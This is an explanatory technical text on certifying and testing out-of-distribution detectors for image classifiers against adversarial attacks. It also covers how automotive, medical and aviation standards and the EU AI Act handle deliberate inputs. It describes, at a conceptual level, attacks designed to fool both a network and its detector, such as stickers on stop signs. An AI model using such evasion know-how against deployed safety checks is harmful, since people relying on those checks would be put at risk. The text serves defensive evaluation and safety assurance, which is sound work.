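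SAEgis sets its threshold to give false alarms on 2% of clean images, but that rate holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. In one test, the features and threshold came from medical images, and the test images were everyday photographs. SAEgis caught all 100 attacked photographs with a precision of 81.9%, meaning that 81.9% of its alarms were correct. It must therefore also have flagged about 22 of the 100 clean photographs, eleven times the target.

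## Using detectors that come with a mathematical guarantee

A detector that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. A certificate proves that no attack can push the detector's score past a given bound, as long as the change to the input stays within a small, fixed limit. Researchers have proved such bounds for several OOD detectors, but the bounds are often too weak to guarantee that the detector flags an attacked input at a practical threshold.

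### From one input to a certified rate

For a single OOD input x, a certificate consists of a budget ε and a number s such that

S(x′) ≥ s for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

If s is above the threshold τ, the detector will flag x and every input an attacker can make from it within the budget. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) distinguishes bounds on a score, such as s, from binary certificates, which prove only that the classifier's label stays the same.

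The certified detection rate is the share of OOD test inputs whose lower bound is above τ. In the earlier example with ten scores, the OOD scores are 0.25, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. If a proof shows that no permitted change can lower an OOD score by more than 0.12, their lower bounds are 0.13, 0.38, 0.58, 0.68 and 0.78. With τ at 0.60, the detector catches three of the five unaltered inputs but is guaranteed to catch only two after a permitted change, so the certified rate is 40%. Comparing the bounds with the unaltered in-distribution scores gives a guaranteed AUROC of 0.80, down from 0.88.

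An input without a certificate may still be safe, because the bound can overestimate the harm an attacker could do. Testing with attacks can underestimate that harm, because the attacks may miss the most damaging change. The true worst case therefore lies between the guaranteed result and the result under the strongest attack tried.

### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in a network with an interval that contains every value the number could take. It starts with x − ε and x + ε for each pixel value and works through the layers. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, the new limits are

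upper = W⁺ · (previous upper) + W⁻ · (previous lower) + b

lower = W⁺ · (previous lower) + W⁻ · (previous upper) + b

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones.

Suppose a tiny network computes h = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) and g = 1.5h − 1, and outputs 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) as its confidence that the input is familiar. At the OOD input (0.5, 0.5), h is 0, g is −1 and the confidence is 0.269.

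| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₁ − 2x₂ | −0.8 to −0.2 | −1.1 to 0.1 |
| h | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| g | −1 | −1 to −0.85 |
| Confidence | 0.269 | 0.269 to 0.299 |

An attacker can't change the confidence at all with the smaller budget, and can't raise it to 0.30 with the larger one. The gradient at (0.5, 0.5) is zero, so PGD might not move from there even when ε is 0.2 and a higher confidence is within reach. The proof still bounds the confidence in that case.

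The intervals in this example are exact, but in larger networks they are usually too wide because IBP ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units both output x₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but with ε at 0.1, IBP gives −0.2 to 0.2. The excess width grows from layer to layer, and for networks trained in the usual way the bounds are too wide to be useful. Developers therefore make tight bounds part of the training goal.

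### GOOD: a ceiling on confidence

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this for a classifier called GOOD. For any two classes k and l, IBP gives an upper limit Dₖₗ on how far the logit of k can exceed the logit of l. The classifier's confidence then can't exceed

maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−Dₖₗ)

With three classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence can be at most 45%, compared with 33% for a network that gives every class the same probability. GOOD trains on outliers, as ALOE does, but it lowers the largest proven Dₖₗ, whereas ALOE lowers the largest loss that PGD happens to find.

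One example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. However the photograph is altered, the confidence stays below 22.7% as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.01 of the pixel range (about 2.6/255). A confidence of 10% would mean no preference among the ten classes.

GOOD works best when the OOD images look nothing like the training data. A version trained on the house numbers in SVHN separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.997 on clean images and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.981 for perturbations up to 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. Its classification accuracy was 96.3%.

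CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because the large collection of outliers still contained pictures of the ten known classes. Forcing low confidence on all the outliers made the network unsure about ordinary images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained a version called GOOD80, which applies the worst-case goal only to the 80% of outliers that are easiest to bound. For the other 20%, training uses only the unaltered image.

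### ProoD: a separate network for the proof

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, keep an ordinary classifier and add a small network, the discriminator, for the proof. The discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that an image is familiar. With K classes, the combined system, ProoD, gives class i the probability

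q(x) · pᵢ(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Even if an attacker pushes the classifier's own confidence to 100%, the combined confidence can't exceed 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · q(x′), so only q needs a proven bound. If the tiny network above were the discriminator for a ten-class problem, the upper bound on the combined confidence at ε = 0.2 would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.299, or 0.37.

The discriminator is poor at detecting unaltered OOD images, so Meinke and colleagues raise its logit by a constant, which makes the detector rely more on the classifier. This improves detection of those images but weakens the guarantee. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which in the tiny network would raise the limit on g from −0.85 to 2.15 and the ceiling from 0.37 to 0.91.

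The table shows results for CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Only the OOD images are attacked, with a budget of 0.01. Outlier exposure is ordinary training with outliers and no attacks. The last three columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

| System | AUROC, clean | AUROC, guaranteed | OOD accepted, clean | OOD accepted, attacked | OOD accepted, proven maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
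| Outlier exposure | 0.911 | 0 | 52% | 99.9% | 100% |
| GOOD80 | 0.767 | 0.471 | 65% | 85% | 100% |
| ProoD | 0.898 | 0.461 | 48% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | 0.629 | 0.571 | 84% | 87% | 87.5% |

ProoD classified 95.0% of images correctly, the same as a normally trained network, while GOOD80 reached only 87.4%. ProoD's bound is also tight, since the strongest attack lowered its AUROC to 0.468, just above the guaranteed minimum of 0.461. But at a practical threshold, the attack got almost every OOD image accepted, because the proven limit on confidence is too high to cause a rejection. The discriminator alone has a useful bound, since it provably catches at least 12.5% of attacked images, but it misses 84% of unaltered ones. All four systems would have D = 10 on the medical rating scale if each accepted image led to a dangerous failure. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge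 that no current method, including theirs, can give meaningful bounds on this miss rate.

Although the guarantees are low, attack-based results are not a better basis for credit. Meinke and colleagues also tested the published ATOM models and found almost no robustness to perturbations of 0.01, although near-perfect robustness had been reported at 8/255, which is about three times as large.

ProoD needs little memory or computation to run. The discriminator takes up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for the GOOD network, and each image needs one pass through the discriminator and one through the classifier. Testers calculate the bounds beforehand, so the product doesn't have to compute any intervals. Training the discriminator took about 16 hours on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and 44 hours for a set of ImageNet animals. GOOD's training is less stable, and on CIFAR-100 every classifier it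 produced had less than 25% accuracy.

### Proofs from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of a network's layers, so it works for large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and combines the network's outputs. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one, which limits how much the combined output can change. The size of the attacker's change is usually measured by its L2 norm.

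Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, combine the outputs by taking their median. For any change with a distortion below r, the new median lies between two percentiles of the scores around the original image:

lower percentile = Φ(−r/σ), upper percentile = Φ(r/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the alarm threshold τ is 0.40. For r = 0.125, the lower and upper limits on the median are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile of an OOD image's suspicion scores is 0.48, no change of size r or less can bring the median below 0.48, so the alarm is guaranteed. For r = 0.25, the lower limit is the 16th percentile. If that percentile is 0.35, it is below τ and the alarm is no longer guaranteed.

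Taking the median score gives a much stronger bound than taking the average. The bound on an average depends on the lowest and highest scores the detector could ever produce, and energy and Mahalanobis distance have no upper limit. A few extreme scores hardly move the median. Chiang and colleagues developed the median method for networks that draw boxes around objects, where it limits how far each edge of a box can move, but it works for any numerical score without retraining. Stoica and colleagues take a similar median in ROSS but claim only empirical resistance to attacks.

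A tester estimates the percentiles from a finite number of noisy copies, and so uses slightly more extreme percentiles to make the bound hold with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. The proof applies only to the smoothed score, so the product has to process many noisy copies of every image in operation, which may take longer than the fault tolerant time interval.

Larger budgets quickly become impractical. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a distortion of 1.74, about seven times a σ of 0.25. The lower percentile would then be about two in a trillion, far too small to estimate from any practical number of copies. More noise would help, but it would also hide what is in the image.

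### DISTRO and its two guarantees

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) puts a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier. The resulting system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's discriminator and therefore its guarantee for changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. The results below are averages over several OOD datasets, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

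| | ProoD | DISTRO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, clean | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| AUROC, attacked | 0.642 | 0.832 |
| AUROC, guaranteed | 0.596 | 0.595 |
| OOD accepted, clean | 5% | 5% |
| OOD accepted, attacked | 86% | 35% |
| OOD accepted, proven maximum | 100% | 100% |

The diffusion model improves only the results under attack. Franco and colleagues note that it makes gradients more variable and standard attacks less effective, so part of the gain may come from a weaker attack.

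They also report a guaranteed AUROC of 0.890 for L2 changes, which does not support the claim of a guarantee. If the smoothed confidence p is above one half, their theorem limits the confidence after an attack to

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p), for any distortion below σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With their σ of 0.12 and p = 0.6, the limit is 0.80 for a distortion of up to 0.03. Once p exceeds about 0.67, the limit is above 1 and says nothing. When p is one half or less, the theorem gives no radius, and Franco and colleagues assign the image a confidence of 0, as if the detector had recognised it perfectly as OOD.

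They then rank both the ordinary and the OOD images by these limits. Since the limit rises with p, this gives the same order as ranking by the smoothed confidence without an attack, apart from ties at 0. The 0.890 therefore measures ordinary detection on noisy images. A fixed radius for all OOD images would have given a real guarantee, because the same argument shows that a distortion of 0.03 can raise any smoothed confidence by at most 0.20. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 noisy copies per image.

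### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has reduced the computation that smoothing needs and applied certificates to other kinds of data. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), standard smoothing on ImageNet needed 2,000 passes through the network per image and certified the labels of 70% of images for a distortion of 0.14. The paper's substitute needs 51 passes and approves 56% of images. It compares a score that takes little compute with a threshold set on a sample of ordinary images.

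The method is more efficient because its guarantee is weaker. On average, at most 5% of future inputs can be both approved and changed to a different label, but the proof doesn't apply to any particular input. It also requires that the images, before an attacker alters them, come from the same source as the sample. An attacker who can choose which image to alter could look for the exceptions. The method certifies classifier labels and has not been applied to OOD detection.

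Several certificates cover anomaly detectors, which look for unusual data without sorting it into classes. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) uses percentile smoothing for measurements over time. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) proves that an input change of size ε can move its detector's score by at most (L + 1)ε, where L limits how fast the network's output can change. The bound requires only one evaluation of the score, but it is useful only if L is known and small. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026), the version with a proof had a mean AUROC of 0.851 on six datasets, against 0.908 for the version without one.

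For language models, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses intervals to certify a detector of toxic prompts. The proof covers only limited changes to the word embeddings, so it doesn't cover a rewording that changes them more. None of these results certifies a high detection rate for an image OOD detector at 8/255.

### Where the proofs stop

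Most certified budgets for natural photographs are far smaller than those in the attack studies. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 falls from 0.461 at a budget of 0.01 to 0.392 at 8/255. The ImageNet distortion of 0.14 is even smaller, because when spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, it changes each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

Each proof also covers only small changes to one tested input. How often other unfamiliar inputs would get equally good bounds has to be estimated from a sample. If 650 of 1,000 random OOD images have a certificate, about 65% of further images from the same source should have one, give or take three percentage points. Another source can give a very different result. The version of GOOD trained on MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.3, had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.994 against greyscale photographs, 0.780 against pictures of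 clothing and 0.033 against handwritten letters, although its AUROC on unaltered letters was 0.990. An attacker who can choose the starting image will pick one without a certificate, so even a certified rate of 90% may offer little protection if the attacker needs only one success.

As with ATD, ProoD's robustness on OOD images doesn't extend to ordinary images altered to get a wrong label, which its proof doesn't cover. The proof also doesn't rule out false alarms. Meinke and colleagues combined their discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier that withstood attacks on 58.5% of CIFAR-10 images. The discriminator never changes the label, so adding it left this figure the same, but there is no guarantee that the combined detector will flag the successful attacks on the other 41.5%.

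Other certificates address these errors directly. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) flags any image whose label it can't prove to be stable within the budget. If an attacker alters a correctly labelled image within that budget and changes its label, the original is within the same budget of the altered image and has a different label, so the proof must fail and the altered image is flagged. The method catches every such attack, but it also raises false alarms on genuine images near a class boundary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) applies IBP to a classifier with several extra classes for attacked inputs.

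*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector meant to do the same fast enough for real-time use. It relies on the margin, which is the gap between the classifier's score for its chosen class and the next-highest score. The margin is zero at a class boundary, so an image that an attack has pushed just across one has a small margin. If a distortion of 1 can change the margin by at most 2, an attack with a budget of 0.1 that changes the predicted class can reach a margin of at most 0.2, and rejecting every image with a margin up to 0.2 catches it. Neither this rule nor the stability test catches an unaltered image that the classifier gets wrong with a large margin.

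Attacks that exceed the budget can also receive certificates. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different label and doesn't show that the present label is right. A classifier that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every image. They also warn that attackers can use the certified distances to search more efficiently, so a product shouldn't report those distances to untrusted users.

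An analyst has to check which quantity a proof limits. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies the false alarm rate of a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives. When an attacker moved OOD inputs three quarters of the way towards familiar ones, the average false alarm rate stayed below 6%, as the proof guaranteed, but the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

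Physical attacks usually need different proofs. A guarantee limited to changes of 0.01 per value does not cover printed patches. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) adapts interval bounds to patches, for classifiers. Cullen and colleagues add that the usual distance limits are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. For example, moving a road sign sideways by a few pixels leaves it looking the same to a driver, but can change the values along its edges by most of the brightness range.

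## Finding what safety and security rules require for deliberate inputs

Attack tests and proofs don't help a product unless somebody is responsible for producing them. Safety engineers study faults and poor performance while security engineers study attackers, and Armato and colleagues noted that the car industry has often kept the two analyses apart. As a result, a detector can go untested against attacks. The safety team relies on it to catch wrong outputs and measures it on fog, glare and unknown objects. The security team protects the radio links, the software updates and the car's internal network, and may not know that the safety argument depends on a detector score that a printed pattern can lower.

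When a car's camera network misses a stop sign because of a sticker, the rules that apply depend on why the sticker is there. If someone stuck it there as a joke, the miss is a weakness of the network that the safety team should have looked for. If someone computed the pattern to fool the network and its detector, the miss is the result of an attack, even though the car behaves the same way. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also distinguishes adversarial from non-adversarial causes of a changed output.

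### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks on the road

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's electronics, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A network that runs as its developers built it but misreads an unusual image has no fault of this type. Neither does a detector that correctly computes a low score for an image designed to get one. The 2018 edition requires companies to maintain "effective communication channels" between functional safety and cybersecurity, and an annex gives advice on how the two can interact, but neither provision calls for either team to attack the detector.

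ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", where a system has no fault but doesn't perform well enough, such as when a network fails to recognise a sign under snow. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, "cybersecurity threats", and feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. It does include reasonably foreseeable misuse. The analysis therefore covers the joker's sticker but not the computed one, and quoting its coverage figures for attacks goes beyond the standard's scope. ISO lists the standard as due for revision, so the scope could change.

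ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a publicly available specification, rather than a full standard, for AI in road vehicles. It addresses systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies" of AI elements. These categories describe what goes wrong in the AI element, regardless of who caused it, so an analyst could argue that a network fooled by a computed sticker has an output insufficiency. The categories leave open which team has to produce the evidence about attackers. The safer reading is that the safety team has to make sure the evidence exists, even if the security team produces it.

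### Attack feasibility in place of failure frequency

ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, is the one that deals with attackers. In its threat analysis, a team first identifies the parts and data worth protecting, then describes how someone could compromise them and traces the steps of each attack. The team then rates the harm and how easily someone could carry out those steps, which the standard calls attack feasibility. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5.

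A security analysis uses feasibility where a safety analysis uses frequency. Engineers can estimate from weather and driving data how often a camera will encounter a snow-covered sign. An attack has no such stable rate, because it may never happen until somebody works out how to do it, and may then happen as often as attackers choose. The standard therefore rates an attack's feasibility as high, medium, low or very low, based on the effort it takes.

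An annex offers a five-factor points system in which more points mean more effort. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The next table applies it to two hypothetical people who want cars to miss a stop sign. One buys a car, extracts the network and its detector, and designs a sticker that fools both. The other prints that design after it has appeared online.

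| Factor | Designing the sticker | Printing a published design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 28, very low | 1, high |

The same sticker's rating goes from the bottom of the scale to the top once somebody shares the design file. A team that rates only the work of designing the sticker will rate the attack "very low" and probably stop there. For a product sold in large numbers with identical software, the rating for a copied sticker is more prudent, unless the design would stop working before it could spread.

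The annex also allows a much coarser rating, based only on the access an attacker needs. Attacks over a network rate high and attacks that need physical access rate very low. This works badly for a sticker, because an analyst might call it a physical attack and rate it very low even though the attacker never touches the car.

It is also easy to overestimate the skill that attackers need, and an analysis that considers only experts who use gradients would miss real attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes some of these. In one case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain and passed to human analysts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The sample includes only attempts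 that made the detector unsure, so we can't tell from it how many others the detector confidently accepted. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including people wearing masks or holding up pictures of somebody else.

A detector lowers the feasibility rating only if getting past it takes more time, skill, knowledge, access or equipment. Most of the joint attacks described earlier used the same optimisation as the unaware attack with another term in the objective, which an expert can add without new equipment. Many detector papers report how much the image has to change, which none of the five factors measures. A result such as "the attack needed 34% more distortion" therefore has no direct effect on the rating. The team would have to show that the larger change makes the attack harder in practice, for instance because the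 pattern no longer fits on the sign.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both errors and attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists measures against several attacks, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the law also calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

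Paragraph 5 requires these measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, but only "where appropriate". A manufacturer could therefore offer a detector as its measure against model evasion. The article doesn't set a detection rate or specify the attacker the detector must withstand, so a test using attacks that don't take the detector into account might seem sufficient. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that a regulator could learn very little from such a test about the resilience that the paragraph requires.

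As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet apply. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the law that summer because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers.

Annex I has two sections, and a product's section decides whether Article 15 applies directly. Medical devices are in Section A. If the medical upload service is a device that needs third-party assessment, Article 15 will apply to it from August 2028. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly and corresponding requirements are to be added to each sector's laws "in due course". The amendment moved machinery to Section B as well. That would affect the factory camera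 only if it were a safety component, such as one that stops a machine when a hand comes too close.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A detector that nobody has attacked could therefore remain in new units well after 2028.

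Technical standards may eventually make paragraph 5 more precise. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The most relevant draft for detectors is iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity. It repeats the list of attacks from Article 15 and is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. If those criteria include an attack on the measure itself, they would close much of the gap.

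Some connected products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only the requirements that their declaration of conformity covers. A reviewer should check whether the declaration covers model evasion, because one that covers only passwords and software updates is irrelevant to a detector's score.

### Machine learning in aircraft

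The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also separates safety and security, but it connects them better than the road standards do. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning has one section on safety assessment and another on information security. In the security section, EASA asks applicants to identify security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning, reduce those risks, and verify that the protection works. An applicant who relies on a detector to catch evasion attacks would have to show that the detector catches them.

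The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A further proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

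EASA's guidance is moving towards systems with less human supervision. A proposed new issue of its concept paper, released for comment, adds "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent during the operation. If no pilot is there to notice a wrong output, a silent failure is more dangerous, so testing the detector against attacks matters more.

### Who asks for an attacker who knows the defence

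NIST's taxonomy gives the clearest answer, stating that defences against evasion "need to be evaluated against strong adaptive attacks". It defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, explicitly including its defences. NIST also cites Tramèr's theorem and the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke, and concludes that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as defending against them in other ways. The current edition dates from March 2025 and is a voluntary reference, so no manufacturer has to follow it.

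| Text | Test against an attacker who knows the defence |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Not required, since its analysis concerns malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | Outside the scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Left open |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Left open for detectors, though penetration testing is among its methods |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Left open, with measures required "where appropriate" |
| EASA concept paper | Left open, though applicants have to verify their protections |
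| NIST taxonomy | Yes, as a recommendation |

The entry for ISO/SAE 21434 is the most promising for a car maker. In a penetration test, specialists attack the product to find weaknesses before others do, and a joint attack on a network and its detector fits that description well. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technical solutions, so the manufacturer has to recognise that the detector is worth attacking. NIST's sentence could then specify the test.

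### One table for failures and attacks

Analyzing safety and security together makes it harder to overlook the detector. In 2014, Christoph Schmittner and colleagues proposed failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which extends FMEA. A team using it lists what an attacker could make each part do, which vulnerability would allow this, and who might try, as well as the ways the part could fail.

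In FMVEA, the team estimates an attack's likelihood by considering how easily outsiders can reach the system, how common its technology is, and how motivated and capable the attacker is. Car makers can use the feasibility rating from ISO/SAE 21434 for this step, so they don't need two scales for the same attack.

Here is how the missed stop sign might look in such an analysis, with the two causes side by side.

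| Step | Failure | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part | Camera network with an OOD detector | The same |
| What goes wrong | Sign missed, no alarm | The same |
| Cause | Snow covers half the sign | Sticker designed to fool network and detector |
| Weakness | Few snowy signs in the training data | Anyone can change what the camera sees, and both scores depend on it |
| Likelihood | Frequency, from weather and driving data | Feasibility, very low for the designer and high for a published design |
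| Effect | Car enters the junction without stopping | The same |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence for the detector | Alarm rate on natural misses | Alarm rate under a joint attack |

Both columns require mostly the same work, so a team that has done the FMEA can copy the part, the effect and the severity. Feasibility replaces frequency in one row. The last row isn't a standard part of the method, but a team that relies on a detector should add it, because an empty cell under "Attack" shows that nobody has run the test.

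The team also needs evidence of an attack's effect. The stop-sign study described earlier showed that fooling the object detector doesn't always make the car run the sign. The team should therefore test the whole vehicle before rating an attack's severity at 10, or keep the 10 and label it a cautious assumption.

The team also has to keep the two likelihoods separate. "Once in 10,000 hours" can't be added to "high feasibility", and averaging the two columns would hide the attack among a large number of ordinary winter days. Each column needs its own priority and detector rating. FMVEA can't supply the attack results needed for that rating, and it works only if someone on the team knows both that the safety analysis relies on the detector and that a sticker can be designed to evade it.

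## Assigning detection credit in the failure analysis

The analyst should split each failure mode into rows by cause and rate the detector separately in each row. Using just two columns, one for failures and one for attacks, would still mix causes that need different ratings. A detector may flag most unfamiliar inputs but miss most ordinary errors, and it may catch an attacker who ignores it but miss one who has studied it.

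### One row for each cause

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) separates intentional failures, which an active adversary causes, from unintentional ones. To rate a detector, we need to split both categories again. Unintentional failures need separate rows for ordinary errors and novel inputs, because a good OOD detector can be useless at finding errors on familiar inputs, as GRAM was. We also need to separate unaware attacks from adaptive ones, since detectors that caught 98% of unaware attacks have caught none of the adaptive ones. The table applies these splits to the medical upload service.

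| Cause | Example | Likelihood | Evidence for the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary error | The model misses a small tumour in a normal scan | Frequency | Alarm rate on wrong outputs for ordinary scans |
| Novel input | Somebody uploads a knee by mistake | Frequency | Alarm rate on the unfamiliar images that users really send |
| Unaware attack | A user alters a scan with a tool that targets only the model | Feasibility | Lowest alarm rate over standard attacks |
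| Adaptive attack | A user alters a scan or a knee so that it also passes the detector | Feasibility | Lowest alarm rate over attacks on the whole system |
| False-alarm attack | A user alters good scans so that the detector rejects them | Feasibility | Highest rejection rate that an attacker can force |

The detector is part of the cause in the false-alarm row, because this failure could not happen without a fallback state that the detector can trigger. The severity depends on the fallback, and is usually higher when a car brakes than when a scan goes to a physician. If a team adds a detector but omits this row, its analysis counts the benefit of the alarm without the harm.

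Evidence about missed attacks can't fill the false-alarm row, because a defence may work in only one direction. *HALO* (2025) shows this in a two-dimensional toy model. Training on attacked familiar points protected the detector against attacks on familiar points but not on unfamiliar ones, and vice versa. The detector resisted both kinds of attack only when it was trained on both. PRO, a detector that searches around each image for a less familiar score, shows the same imbalance on real images. In tests by Stoica and colleagues at a budget of 8/255, adding PRO to the GEN score raised the AUROC from 0.26 to 0.56 against false-alarm attacks, but only from 0.04 to 0.11 against attacks that hide OOD images.

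The procedure then has five steps:

1. Copy the failure mode into one row per cause. Strike out the rows that the threat model excludes, and write down the condition that excludes them, such as a locked camera housing.
2. Give ordinary errors and novel inputs a frequency, and give each attack a feasibility rating.
3. Attach the evidence to its row, together with the source of the test inputs, the threshold, the false alarm rate and the software version.
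4. Rate the detector in each row from that row's evidence alone. If there is no evidence, use the rating for a system without a detector.
5. Set a priority for each row and don't merge the rows afterwards.

For the third step, Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. Many published detection rates allow 5% false alarms, which may be more than a busy product can tolerate. For the fourth, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) advises analysts to look for "exacerbating factors" that could make a safety measure less effective. For example, a physician may have stopped reading the alarms, which can lower the credit in every row.

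### ROSS in the rows

Suppose the upload service used ROSS, the add-on that scores noisy copies of an image, with GEN as the underlying score. The published tests used CIFAR-10 photographs instead of scans, so these ratings only illustrate the method. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ROSS accepted 45.8% of OOD images without an attack and 88.1% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. If every accepted OOD image leads to a dangerous failure, coverage is 54% for novel inputs and at most 12% for attacked ones.

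| Cause | Published evidence | Coverage | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary error | None | Unknown | 10 |
| Novel input | 45.8% of OOD images accepted | 54% | 10 |
| Unaware attack | None for ROSS itself | Unknown | 10 |
| Adaptive attack on a novel input | 88.1% accepted | At most 12% | 10 |
| Adaptive attack on a familiar input | None | Unknown | 10 |
| False-alarm attack | No rejection rate at a fixed threshold | – | Not rated |

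On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, 54% coverage gets D = 10, the same rating as no detector. A fault tree with actual probabilities would be a fairer way to credit ROSS. If field data supported the 54%, the analyst could claim in the tree that the detector roughly halves the silent failures from novel inputs.

The closest evidence for the unaware row comes from Lorenz and colleagues, who tested plain GEN on the same type of network. GEN accepted 99.5% of the images from a PGD attack on the classifier and 44% of those from DeepFool, so its lowest detection rate was 0.5%. Adding ROSS might raise or lower that rate.

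Stoica and colleagues also report an FPR95 of 88.3% for attacks on familiar images, but this figure doesn't belong in the false-alarm row. They calculate it with a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the attacked images, whereas a product keeps the threshold it was released with. The analyst needs the share of good images that an attacker can push past that fixed threshold. The published averages, including the AUROC of 0.57, are consistent with any share from 5% to about 90%.

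Even the 54% is a benchmark rate, and the rate in the field could be very different. It averages six datasets with equal weight, including handwritten digits and house numbers, and a hospital is unlikely to receive images in those proportions. With ImageNet as the familiar data, ROSS caught 70% of the images from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but only 23% of those from SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble the familiar ones. If users mostly send images like those in SSB-Hard, the average is far too high.

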